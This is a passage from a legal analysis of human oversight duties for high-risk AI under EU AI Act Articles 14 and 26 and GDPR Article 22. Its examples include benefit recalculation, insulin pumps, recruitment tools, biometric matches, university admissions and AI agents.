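| Disregard | Gives the system's calculation no weight | None, because the cut has already taken effect |
| Override | Replaces €150 with €600 as the agency's decision | Correct payments from April, but €450 is still missing for March |
| Reverse | Pays the missing €450 and cancels the recorded debt | The claimant gets the March money and no longer owes anything |
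| Stop | Halts the automatic recalculation | None for past payments, but the system cannot repeat the error in April |

If the system had only made a recommendation on 1 March and the official had then worked out the benefit independently, disregarding the system's calculation would have been enough. Now that the payment has been made, the claimant needs both an override and a reversal. The agency may also need to stop the system, because other claimants who received back wages may have lost money in the same way.

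These interventions need different software. For an override, the system must accept the official's figure, send it to the payment software and keep it. If the system doesn't keep the figure, it may read the same income data on 1 April and cut the benefit again. For a reversal, it must have stored the earlier amount and a list of everything that followed from the cut, including the debt entry and any notice to another authority. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

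Software cannot reverse every effect of a decision. The agency can pay the €450 on 11 March, but if the claimant has missed the rent and lost the flat, the payment will not restore the tenancy. Because the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse, AESIA usually recommends a "human in the loop" for them, where a person approves each action before it takes effect. In its family-aid example, an official confirms every amount. With the alternative, a "human on the loop", the system acts first and a person can reverse the action later.

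Article 14 does not require approval in advance, but AESIA's advice is sound for cuts to money that people live on, because a wrong cut can seriously harm the claimant and a delay of a few days has little effect on the agency. The GDPR already gives the agency a reason to follow that advice, since the cut on 1 March was a solely automated decision and needed an exception under Article 22.

The agency must also decide what happens to payments while the system is off. If the stop function blocks the entire payment run, thousands of people will go without rent money because of an error that affected a few. A better safe state is to continue paying the amounts that applied before the faulty recalculation. Some claimants will receive too much for a month or two, but that is usually easier to correct than a missed payment.

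### Why halting an insulin pump can be dangerous

An insulin pump, another of AESIA's examples, shows more clearly why "halt" and "safe state" are separate requirements. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. An automated pump reads their blood sugar from a sensor and adjusts the insulin supply, typically every five minutes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar until the patient loses consciousness. An interruption of several hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood, because pumps use fast-acting insulin and the patient has no long-lasting reserve.

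The safe state therefore depends on what has gone wrong:

- If the algorithm is delivering too much insulin, the pump should suspend delivery for a limited time and sound an alarm.
- If the sensor has failed, the pump should stop its automatic adjustments and return to a fixed background rate that a doctor has set.
- If the tube is blocked, no software setting will help, and the pump must warn the patient to inject insulin another way.

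A switch that only cuts the power would halt the pump, but it would not meet Article 14(4)(e). The provider has to consider each kind of fault and design a suitable response. Pump makers already have to do some of this, because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires them to reduce the risks from a single fault in a programmable device as far as possible.

AESIA recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan to restore the process the system supports. A benefits agency may be able to restore its service the next day, but an insulin pump has to start a replacement supply of insulin as soon as its algorithm stops. The provider must therefore build that supply into the device rather than leave it to a hospital's continuity plan.

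A doctor also cannot approve every adjustment the pump makes in advance. In AESIA's example, a doctor checks each proposed dose against the patient's blood values before the patient takes it. This works if the system proposes a few doses a day, but a pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day. In a realistic design, the doctor sets a target and a maximum dose that the algorithm cannot exceed, the patient responds to alarms, and the doctor reviews the accumulated data at the next appointment.

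### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves most of these details to providers. A European technical standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to help them. According to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on human oversight for use in any sector. Its main audience is organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so in the AI Act's terms it is chiefly for providers.

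DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires on each.

| Part of the draft | Subjects in the headings |
|---|---|
| Risk management (5.2) | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; selection of measures; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments |
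| Categories of measure (5.3) | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
| Measures for the deployer (5.4) | Conditions and documentation; limitations on residual risk; notifications |
| Automation bias and interpretation (5.5 and 5.6) | Awareness and testing; support for interpreting outputs; training material |
| Intervention functions (5.7) | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |
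| Remote biometric identification (5.8) | Review process; independence and competence of reviewers |
| Documentation (6) | Instructions for use; technical documentation |

The draft treats disregard, override and reverse as separate functions, so a provider would be unwise to assume that a single "reject" button covers all three. The heading "safe state transition" fits the insulin pump better than "stop" because it concerns a change of state.

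The three categories of measure differ in when a person becomes involved. In the ordinary sense of the words, an official who checks a sample of last month's benefit decisions carries out a retrospective review. If the system notifies the official of every proposed cut above €100, the official's response is an alert-triggered intervention. Continuous monitoring is closer to what a control-room operator does when watching a power network throughout a shift.

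Reaction time helps a provider choose among these functions. People need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system needs time to respond. If all this takes longer than the time before harm occurs, intervention will come too late. In the housing benefit case, four days passed between the wrong calculation and the payment, which was enough time for an official to respond to an alert. A monthly review would have missed the payment date. Overload is a related problem, because an official who can handle 20 alerts a day may miss the important one among 500.

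The draft is still at an early stage of adoption. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July 2026. DIN published the German edition on 7 August and took comments on it in a public enquiry until 7 October. No result appears to have been published by early December.

prEN 18229-3 may be published quickly. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards under which they can publish a standard after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-3, the first edition could contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out.

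According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the Act and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted one published standard, on quality management, from the set requested for high-risk AI. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

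In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The concern is serious for human oversight because a private committee may end up deciding in detail how much control officials, doctors and other overseers have in practice. Until the Official Journal cites a final text, a provider can use the draft as a checklist but must still justify its design under Article 14.

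### The limits of "as appropriate and proportionate"

The five abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". This could mean that every system must offer all five and only their form can vary, or that a provider may omit an ability that would serve no purpose in a particular system.

The flexible reading fits the words better, since "as appropriate" would add little if every ability were always appropriate. It also avoids absurd results, such as requiring a reverse function for a system that releases fire-extinguishing gas, which cannot be put back. The provider of such a system would instead have to put more effort into preventing false alarms and letting people block the release in time.

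A provider can adjust the abilities listed in Article 14(4) to the risk, but cannot conclude that oversight as a whole is disproportionate. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" appears in paragraph 4, on how the system enables overseers, while paragraph 1 requires without that qualification that people can effectively oversee the system. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a requirement for every high-risk system. The words "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 do not exempt the provider from ensuring oversight either. They apply to measures built into the system, and if building one in is impossible, the provider must still identify adequate measures for the deployer to take.

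Oversight can be quite light when it is proportionate to a modest risk. If a system only suggests the order in which staff read applications for a training course, and staff read them all, a pause function and a weekly check of the rankings may be enough. The same measures would be inadequate if the system rejected applicants itself.

Providers who argue that their systems act too fast for anyone to follow often confuse the speed of the calculation with the speed of its consequences. Suppose a benefits system reassesses 200,000 claims overnight and proposes to cut 2% of them. Nobody can follow the calculations as they happen, but the 4,000 cuts do not have to take effect the next morning. At ten minutes per case, 18 officials could review all of them in a working week. The provider can build in the delay this review needs, so the remaining obstacle is the cost of staffing it, which the agency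 may find high.

In other cases the speed is unavoidable. Suppose an electricity network uses an AI safety component to disconnect a power line after a short circuit. Such equipment often has to act within about a tenth of a second, while a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a light. Waiting for human approval would defeat the component's purpose.

Engineers have to oversee this component before and after each disconnection. They can set limits that the AI cannot change, decide not to use it in particular situations, such as maintenance or other unusual conditions, review every disconnection, and switch to conventional protection if the AI performs badly. Article 14 leaves room for this approach because it requires effective oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use" but does not require a person to approve or follow every action.

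One can object that this is no longer real oversight, since nobody can prevent an individual mistake. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible, and they warn that a poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The warning would apply to a network operator that made an engineer watching a screen answerable for decisions taken in a tenth of a second. It applies much less to engineers who set the limits and can take the component out of service. For them, the legal question is whether these powers reduce the remaining risk enough.

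Effective oversight will sometimes be impossible. A system might act too fast for people to intervene, cause severe and irreversible harm, and behave too unpredictably for people to set reliable limits beforehand. Article 14 contains no exemption for such a system. If neither the provider nor the deployer can make oversight effective, the provider cannot meet Article 14(1) and may not lawfully market the system once the high-risk rules apply. The draft standard's clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible may describe acceptable substitutes, but a standard cannot remove a duty that the AI Act imposes.

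## The people who oversee and the two-person check for biometric matches

Article 14 of the AI Act governs what the software must allow people to do. Article 26 governs the deployer (the organisation that uses the software) and the people it puts in charge of oversight. Both articles start to apply on the same dates, which for recruitment tools means 2 December 2027. The Article 4 duty to support AI literacy already applies.

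### The deployer's duties while the system is in use

Article 26(1), as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use high-risk systems according to the instructions for use. Suppose a retail chain buys an AI tool to rank applicants for store manager jobs, and the instructions limit the tool to CVs in German or English. The chain needs a procedure, such as a language check at upload, that sends Polish CVs straight to a recruiter, because forwarding the manual to the recruiters would not be enough.

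Under Article 26(2), the chain must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 26(3) lets the chain decide how to organise its resources for this, so it can appoint one recruiter, a rotating team or outside contractors.

Article 26(5) requires the chain to monitor the tool. If the share of women among the 50 highest-ranked applicants falls from 40% to 15% after a software update, although the applicants are much the same as before, the chain has "reason to consider" that the tool may threaten a fundamental right, in this case non-discrimination. Even without proof of discrimination, it must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

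This duty to suspend covers risks that arise even when the deployer follows the instructions. If the ranking went wrong because the chain had fed Polish CVs into the tool, Article 26(1) would already oblige the chain to stop doing so.

Serious incidents require faster reporting. They include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the tool leads the chain to reject women because of their sex, the chain must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must itself follow the reporting rules that Article 73 sets for providers, normally within 15 days.

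Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so banks probably still have to suspend risky systems and report incidents.

### Competence, training, authority and support in a hiring department

The AI Act does not define these four qualities or prescribe a diploma or number of training hours. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will follow. For now, firms tend to assume that an organisational chart is enough, which IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists among the common gaps in compliance. Such a chart does not show whether the person who holds a post can judge a ranking.

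A competent recruiter knows the job well enough to assess applicants without the tool, and knows what the tool's score measures. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process in which software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The score often measures how closely the CV resembles the job description, so an applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement may score higher than a good manager who describes the same experience in other words.

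Extraction is also error-prone because CVs vary so much in layout and wording. If the software misreads a two-column CV and loses five years of experience, the score will still look normal. To find the mistake, the recruiter has to know that such mistakes happen and open the original CV.

Training must therefore cover the specific tool. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends training on the system's design measures, the monitoring screens and the organisation's own oversight procedures, followed by an assessment to confirm that people have absorbed it. For the retail chain, a sensible assessment would give recruiters past applications with known ranking errors and ask what they would do, which a general online course on AI would not prepare them for.

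The question about authority is whether the recruiter may reject the ranking without a manager's approval. The online commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* says that an overseer must be able to overrule the system without permission, and lacks real authority if a manager reviews each override as an exception. The Act does not say this explicitly, but it is the better reading. A manager who has to approve every departure from the ranking holds the authority, so the chain should make that manager the overseer and provide the training and time the role requires.

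Managers may still check recruiters' work afterwards, provided that they check accepted rankings as well as rejected ones. If managers question only the overrides, recruiters will soon learn to accept the ranking. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that people who can override the system are penalised for doing so. This is an opinion piece rather than a study, but the problem it describes is plausible, including at companies that dismiss experienced staff and rehire them as contractors to supervise the software. Article 26(2) allows a contractor to be an overseer, but a contractor who fears losing the next contract may have formal authority to override the system without feeling able to use it.

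Support includes time, access to the original applications and someone who can answer technical questions. The Act sets no minimum time per file, so the employer has to work it out from the task. Suppose the chain receives 300 applications, and a recruiter needs six minutes to read a CV, compare it with the score and note a reason. The review takes 30 hours, or four working days. If management allows one day, each file gets 90 seconds, which is too little even for a highly competent recruiter.

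The chain could instead have recruiters read only the 60 highest-ranked applications, but the other 240 would then be rejected by solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts.

### AI literacy after the omnibus

AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, so it applies to the chain's customer chatbot as well as its recruitment tool.

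The original Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider those people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected, but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the rule changed because strict obligations did not suit every type of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular.

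The duty in Article 4 is weaker but still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model, so an employer must make an effort but is not responsible for the result. An employer that does nothing breaches the article. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Once Article 26 applies, this lower standard will not be enough for overseers. The people a deployer assigns to oversight must actually "have" the necessary competence, and recital 91 of the AI Act treats an adequate level of AI literacy as part of it. If a recruiter attends the course and still cannot interpret the scores, the chain may have complied with Article 4, but it is not allowed to appoint that recruiter as an overseer.

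### When a poor interface or a quota defeats oversight

The provider is responsible for what the system allows people to do, and the deployer for the conditions in which they use it. When a recruiter misses an error, the cause of the failure therefore matters more than the fact that they missed it.

| Why the recruiter missed the error | Provider's position | Deployer's position |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows a rank but no way to open the CV | Breach of Article 14 | Must suspend use and report once it has reason to see a risk |
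| The instructions omit a known weakness | Breach of Article 13 | Not at fault for relying on them until it learns of the weakness |
| The employer switched off a CV panel that the instructions require | Normally none | Breach of Article 26(1) |
| Management demands 40 files an hour | Possible breach if this was foreseeable and the design ignores it | Breach of Article 26(2) if careful review takes longer |

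Article 26(3) leaves an employer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, so the employer cannot rely on it to defend the quota if the workload makes those measures unworkable. The lack of a maximum workload in the instructions does not help the employer either, because the duty to give overseers the necessary support is separate from the duty to follow the instructions.

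The provider may share the blame. Article 14 requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider that advertises its tool as a way to screen hundreds of CVs an hour should expect customers to use it that way. It should at least state how long a proper review takes and test the interface at a realistic pace.

Recital 73 goes further by calling for the provider's measures to guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A software company cannot guarantee this alone because it doesn't employ the recruiters or set their targets, but it can specify what they need to know. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers, expects the coming European standard to address competency requirements in the instructions for use. Such a specification would make it easier to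 tell whether the provider asked for too little or the employer appointed the wrong person.

Responsibility for automation bias is harder to allocate, because a badly designed screen and a hurried recruiter can both contribute to the same mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides this responsibility and why the duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and human-AI interaction.

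If the recruitment tool relies on another company's language model, the tool's provider may not know why the model scores some CVs poorly. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps can make it hard for the deployer to maintain meaningful oversight. The provider remains responsible for the tool's compliance, and Article 25(4) requires it to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs.

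### Two people for each biometric match

The AI Act does not specify how many people must oversee most high-risk systems, but Article 14(5) requires at least two for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Face recognition by surveillance camera is the usual example. The rule does not cover one-to-one verification, such as when a gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

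The two-person rule can apply whatever the size of the database, even to a search against a list of 50 people. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, do not distinguish between searching an entire population and comparing against a limited group. AESIA does, calling the first "identification" and the second "recognition".

Suppose national law allows a football stadium to compare spectators' faces with photographs of banned fans, and the system reports a match at the entrance. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may take "no action or decision" on the basis of that match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Until then, stewards may not refuse the spectator entry because of the match or, on the wording, even take them aside because of it. If one reviewer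 confirms the match but the other has doubts, the stewards let the spectator in.

Article 14(5) is one of the provider's design rules, so the provider must build or specify measures that ensure the double check. The stadium must carry them out under Article 26. The draft standard that DIN has published includes the heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests software that withholds a match until both reviewers have confirmed it.

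The Act does not define "separately". Recital 73, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation or for different ones, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. The recital also states that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it can be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically.

To verify a match, in the ordinary sense of the word, each person has to compare the images and reach their own conclusion. A supervisor who countersigns the operator's finding without looking at the faces has not verified the match. It is less clear whether the second reviewer may know what the first decided. The text does not forbid this, but hiding the first decision is safer because the second reviewer might otherwise defer to it.

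A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' errors are independent. If each wrongly confirms 10 out of 100 false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm the same match only once on average. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both will confirm all ten, and the second check will catch none of the first reviewer's errors. Real results will usually lie in between, because a strong resemblance between two people can mislead both reviewers.

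### The exception for police, migration, border control and asylum

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Without such a law, an authority in these fields, such as a police force, must use two reviewers. An internal guideline cannot create the exception. Even where the exception applies, the authority must still meet the general oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

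The case for an exception is strongest when time and staff are short, for example at a small border post at night. However, recital 73 allows the second reviewer to work for another organisation, so an officer elsewhere could check the images remotely within minutes. A wrong match in police or border work can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A law that drops the second check for all such work would therefore be hard to justify.

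### Police searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) adds a separate rule for "post-remote" identification, in which police search recorded material rather than live images. If they use such a system for the targeted search of a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They must make the request beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The article applies the 48-hour limit to the request, although the European Commission's non-binding summary refers to obtaining authorisation within that time.

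Police do not need authorisation when they first try to establish who a possible suspect is, provided that they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that have a direct link to the crime. For example, if a shop camera films a robber, officers may compare the robber's face with a police photo database to find a name. They need authorisation if they then search a week of railway station footage for that suspect. If the court refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

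Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may not run every face at a demonstration through a database to see whether anyone there is wanted. They must document each use in the police file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Member states may adopt stricter rules.

A judge's authorisation to search for a suspect does not replace the reviewers' check that the face in the footage is the suspect's. Even where national law has removed the two-person requirement, Article 26(10) forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

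Article 26(10) will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems that police already use by the earlier date and do not significantly redesign. Until it applies, national law and Directive (EU) 2016/680 continue to govern police use of these systems. The directive already allows police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary.

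## How the legal tests of human involvement differ

Suppose a university uses AI to help select students, and an admissions officer works with its scores. Three legal tests bear on the officer's role, and the result of one does not determine the results of the others. The test under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether the officer took a meaningful part in the decision about an applicant. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, the system is not high-risk if it only prepares or checks human work. The test under Article 14 of the AI Act is whether people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.

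The provider classifies the system before marketing it and builds in the oversight functions. The university, as controller, has to apply Article 22 to the decisions it actually makes. Only Article 22 applies today, and the other two tests will apply to admissions systems from 2 December 2027.

### The four conditions in Article 6(3)

Annex III lists admission to education, so an admissions system is high-risk unless it meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider whose system meets a condition does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

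| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
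| Preparing an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the case |

In each row, the system on the right affects the substance of someone's case. A list of admission rules is the same for every applicant, while a recommendation to refuse a particular applicant is an assessment of that person, even if an officer makes the final decision.

Only the condition on past decisions mentions human review. The system may not replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review. The reviewer should consider the system's finding together with what the original assessor considered. This resembles the standard under Article 22, but here a person has already made an assessment before the AI system is used.

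A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will finish their degree is. The prediction is still profiling when an officer is involved, because the GDPR's definition covers any form of automated processing, including processing in which people take part.

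The rule applies even when the system profiles people other than those it helps to select. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from earlier recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The rule covers only uses on the list, so it does not make a film recommendation service high-risk for profiling its users.

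### Whether human involvement changes the classification

Law firms summarise the Commission's draft differently. Addleshaw Goddard reports that human involvement has no effect on classification, and Freshfields reports that it cannot exempt a system. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the type of human involvement may help to show that a system meets one of the conditions.

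The European Commission's text on Annex III treats human involvement differently at two steps. Whether a use falls under Annex III depends only on the system's intended purpose, not on human involvement. If the provider then relies on the exemption in Article 6(3), the type and degree of human involvement may help to show that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. However, a provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

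The order in which the officer and the software act therefore matters more than the number of people involved. If an officer decides on an application and software then makes the refusal letter clearer, the officer's decision helps justify an exemption. The officer's signature does not help justify one if the software has already scored the applicant. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives a similar example of an HR manager who signs off on a hire from an AI ranking.

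The Commission's draft treats a job-matching tool as high-risk even though recruiters may review, override or supplement its results, because the rankings are a primary input for their decisions. Recruiters with real discretion could keep the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the tool would still have to meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

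### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person as "in the loop" if each decision needs that person's action before it can take effect, and "on the loop" if the system decides by default while the person watches and can step in. For example, if the letters still go out when the admissions officer goes home sick, the officer was on the loop rather than in it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference can be small in practice. An officer is a gate if the software sends a refusal once the officer approves it, and a switch if the software sends it after two hours unless the officer objects, but the screen may look almost the same in both cases.

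People on the loop can set limits before the system starts, intervene while a decision is pending, or review past decisions and adjust how the system handles later ones. According to Baum and Laux, only intervening while a decision is pending can change that decision. Article 14 also lists reversal, which fits this scheme awkwardly because an officer who withdraws a wrongful refusal a week later changes an individual result after it has taken effect.

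### Whether Article 14 calls for someone on the loop

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under Article 14 is an on-the-loop role, in which a person supervises a process from outside and corrects it when necessary. A person whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and can give approval without monitoring anything. Since the Act requires *effective* oversight, it must require someone who is prepared and able to monitor and intervene, and mandatory approval does not guarantee this.

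They contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems to require a person in the loop. A well-designed arrangement with a person on the loop may protect people better than a rubber stamp that satisfies that wording. This is a fair comment on the words "based solely on automated processing", but authorities apply the law more strictly than it suggests. Under WP251, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22.

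The strongest argument against their reading comes from Article 14. Paragraph 5 forbids any action on a remote biometric match until two people have confirmed it. This requirement is a gate, and the Act treats it as an oversight measure. Paragraph 4 singles out automation bias where a system gives recommendations for decisions that people take, which implies that some overseers are also decision-makers. The overseer must also be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which a person deciding a single case is well placed to do.

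Baum and Laux could reply that the biometric check applies "in addition" to ordinary oversight. They also accept that one person can both approve decisions and oversee the system, while warning that someone who runs a process may lack the distance to criticise it. But if one person can do both, Article 14 requires certain powers rather than a particular arrangement, and a person can have those powers in the loop or on the loop.

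That seems the better reading, and it is consistent with Baum and Laux's main warning that an approval button does not prove oversight. It also fits AESIA's advice that a person should usually approve a high-risk system's actions in advance. If the same officer must do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software show where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

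### Four admissions systems under the three tests

The table applies the three tests to four systems that a university might use. The sorting tool assigns applications to the courses that applicants named, and the other three systems evaluate applicants.

| System | Article 22 GDPR (now) | Article 6(3) AI Act (from December 2027) | Article 14 AI Act (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every score in seconds | Solely automated, so the university needs an exception | High-risk | Fails if the clerk is the only overseer |
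| A monitor can halt a fully automatic system | Solely automated, except in cases the monitor decides | High-risk | Can pass if the monitor can notice problems and act in time |
| A tool only sorts files | Normally outside Article 22 | Exempt | Does not apply |
| An agent takes many steps before anyone looks | Solely automated if it refuses applicants itself | High-risk | Doubtful unless it pauses before serious steps |

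**The clerk** is in the loop, because no letter is sent until the clerk clicks to approve it. At five seconds each, the clerk can get through a year's 6,000 applications in just over eight hours. Nobody can read an application in five seconds, and the clerk has no real influence on the results. The provider may still have built every function that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, in which case the university has failed in its duty to give overseers competence, authority and support. The university could appoint another overseer with time to examine the system's results, but that would not make the clerk's approvals meaningful under Article 22 of the GDPR.

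**The monitor** is on the loop. Suppose the system decides at midnight and sends its letters 48 hours later. In that time, the monitor sees acceptance rates by type of school, can open any file and can stop the letters. This may well be effective oversight, but the decisions for most applicants remain solely automated because nobody has considered their cases. When the monitor opens a file, reads it and replaces the result, a person has made that decision.

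A harder case is a monitor who reads every file within the 48 hours and objects to only a few results. By Baum and Laux's definition this person is still on the loop, because the other letters would have gone out anyway. Article 22 does not use that category, however, and a reviewer who considered all the relevant data and had the authority to change each result has a good claim to have taken a meaningful part, even where the result stayed the same. The lack of an objection does not prove that the monitor read the file, so the university should have the monitor record each review.

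The sorting tool closely matches the European Commission's example of a narrow procedural task. People read and decide on every application, so there is normally no automated decision with serious effects. But if the provider adds even a label for "promising" applicants, the tool loses its exemption and becomes high-risk because it now evaluates them, whether or not the committee promises to ignore the label.

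A system that is exempt under the AI Act may also still fall under Article 22. The Commission accepts that a system that flags incomplete forms for applicants to correct may be performing a narrow procedural task. If the university sets the same software to close incomplete applications on the day of the deadline, an applicant can lose a place without anyone having looked at the form. That is arguably a solely automated decision with a significant effect, even though the check is simple.

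### AI agents that act before anyone looks

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as searching, sending messages and using other software. Suppose the university gives an agent 800 late applications. The agent reads certificates, converts foreign grades, asks applicants for missing documents, ranks the applicants, and sends offers and refusals. An officer reads a summary every Friday.

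The provider cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing this work into small tasks. A separate tool that converts file formats might be exempt, but the European Commission assesses linked steps as one system if together they materially influence a decision listed in Annex III. Its draft expressly includes agents that coordinate and interact in this way.

Many agents have no such specific purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, more of them could count as high-risk. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the advertising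 suggests that the agent can be used for them. If the provider has properly excluded admissions and the university uses the agent for admissions anyway, the university becomes the provider.

Overseeing the agent is harder than classifying it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing general patterns afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. They propose that a person set the agent's rules, values and limits in advance and specify when it must hand a case to a human. The person would later check the agent's record against the rules and revise the rules for the next round.

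For the late applications, the officer might allow the agent to request missing documents, forbid it to look for applicants on social media, and require it to hand over any certificate it cannot verify. On Friday the officer might find that the agent had treated a vocational diploma as incomplete schooling, and correct the rule. Baum and colleagues consider this compatible with Article 14 because a readable record helps the overseer monitor the agent, and the hand-over conditions give the overseer chances to intervene.

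Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", which makes it hard to rely on rules alone. The officer who wrote the rules did not foresee the diploma, and by Friday other applicants may have taken the places. Baum and colleagues do not claim that advance rules replace intervention, and they acknowledge that documented rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control.

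Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter on this point. If an officer writes the rules in August and the agent refuses an applicant in September, the officer has not considered that applicant's data. The refusal is therefore solely automated, however good the rules are, and the university currently needs an exception for it.

The university could let the agent do the preparatory work and require it to stop before each refusal. The agent would keep most of its autonomy, since an officer would decide at one point rather than approve every step. The officer would need the original certificates, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake it made in reading them. An officer with enough time and authority could satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and provide much of the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, though the system would remain high-risk.

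Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that the Act's approach to oversight suits autonomous systems poorly. That is a reason to improve the rules or limit what agents do, but providers must still comply with Article 14. Baum and colleagues similarly conclude from their own proposal that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents where such oversight is necessary and current technology cannot support it.

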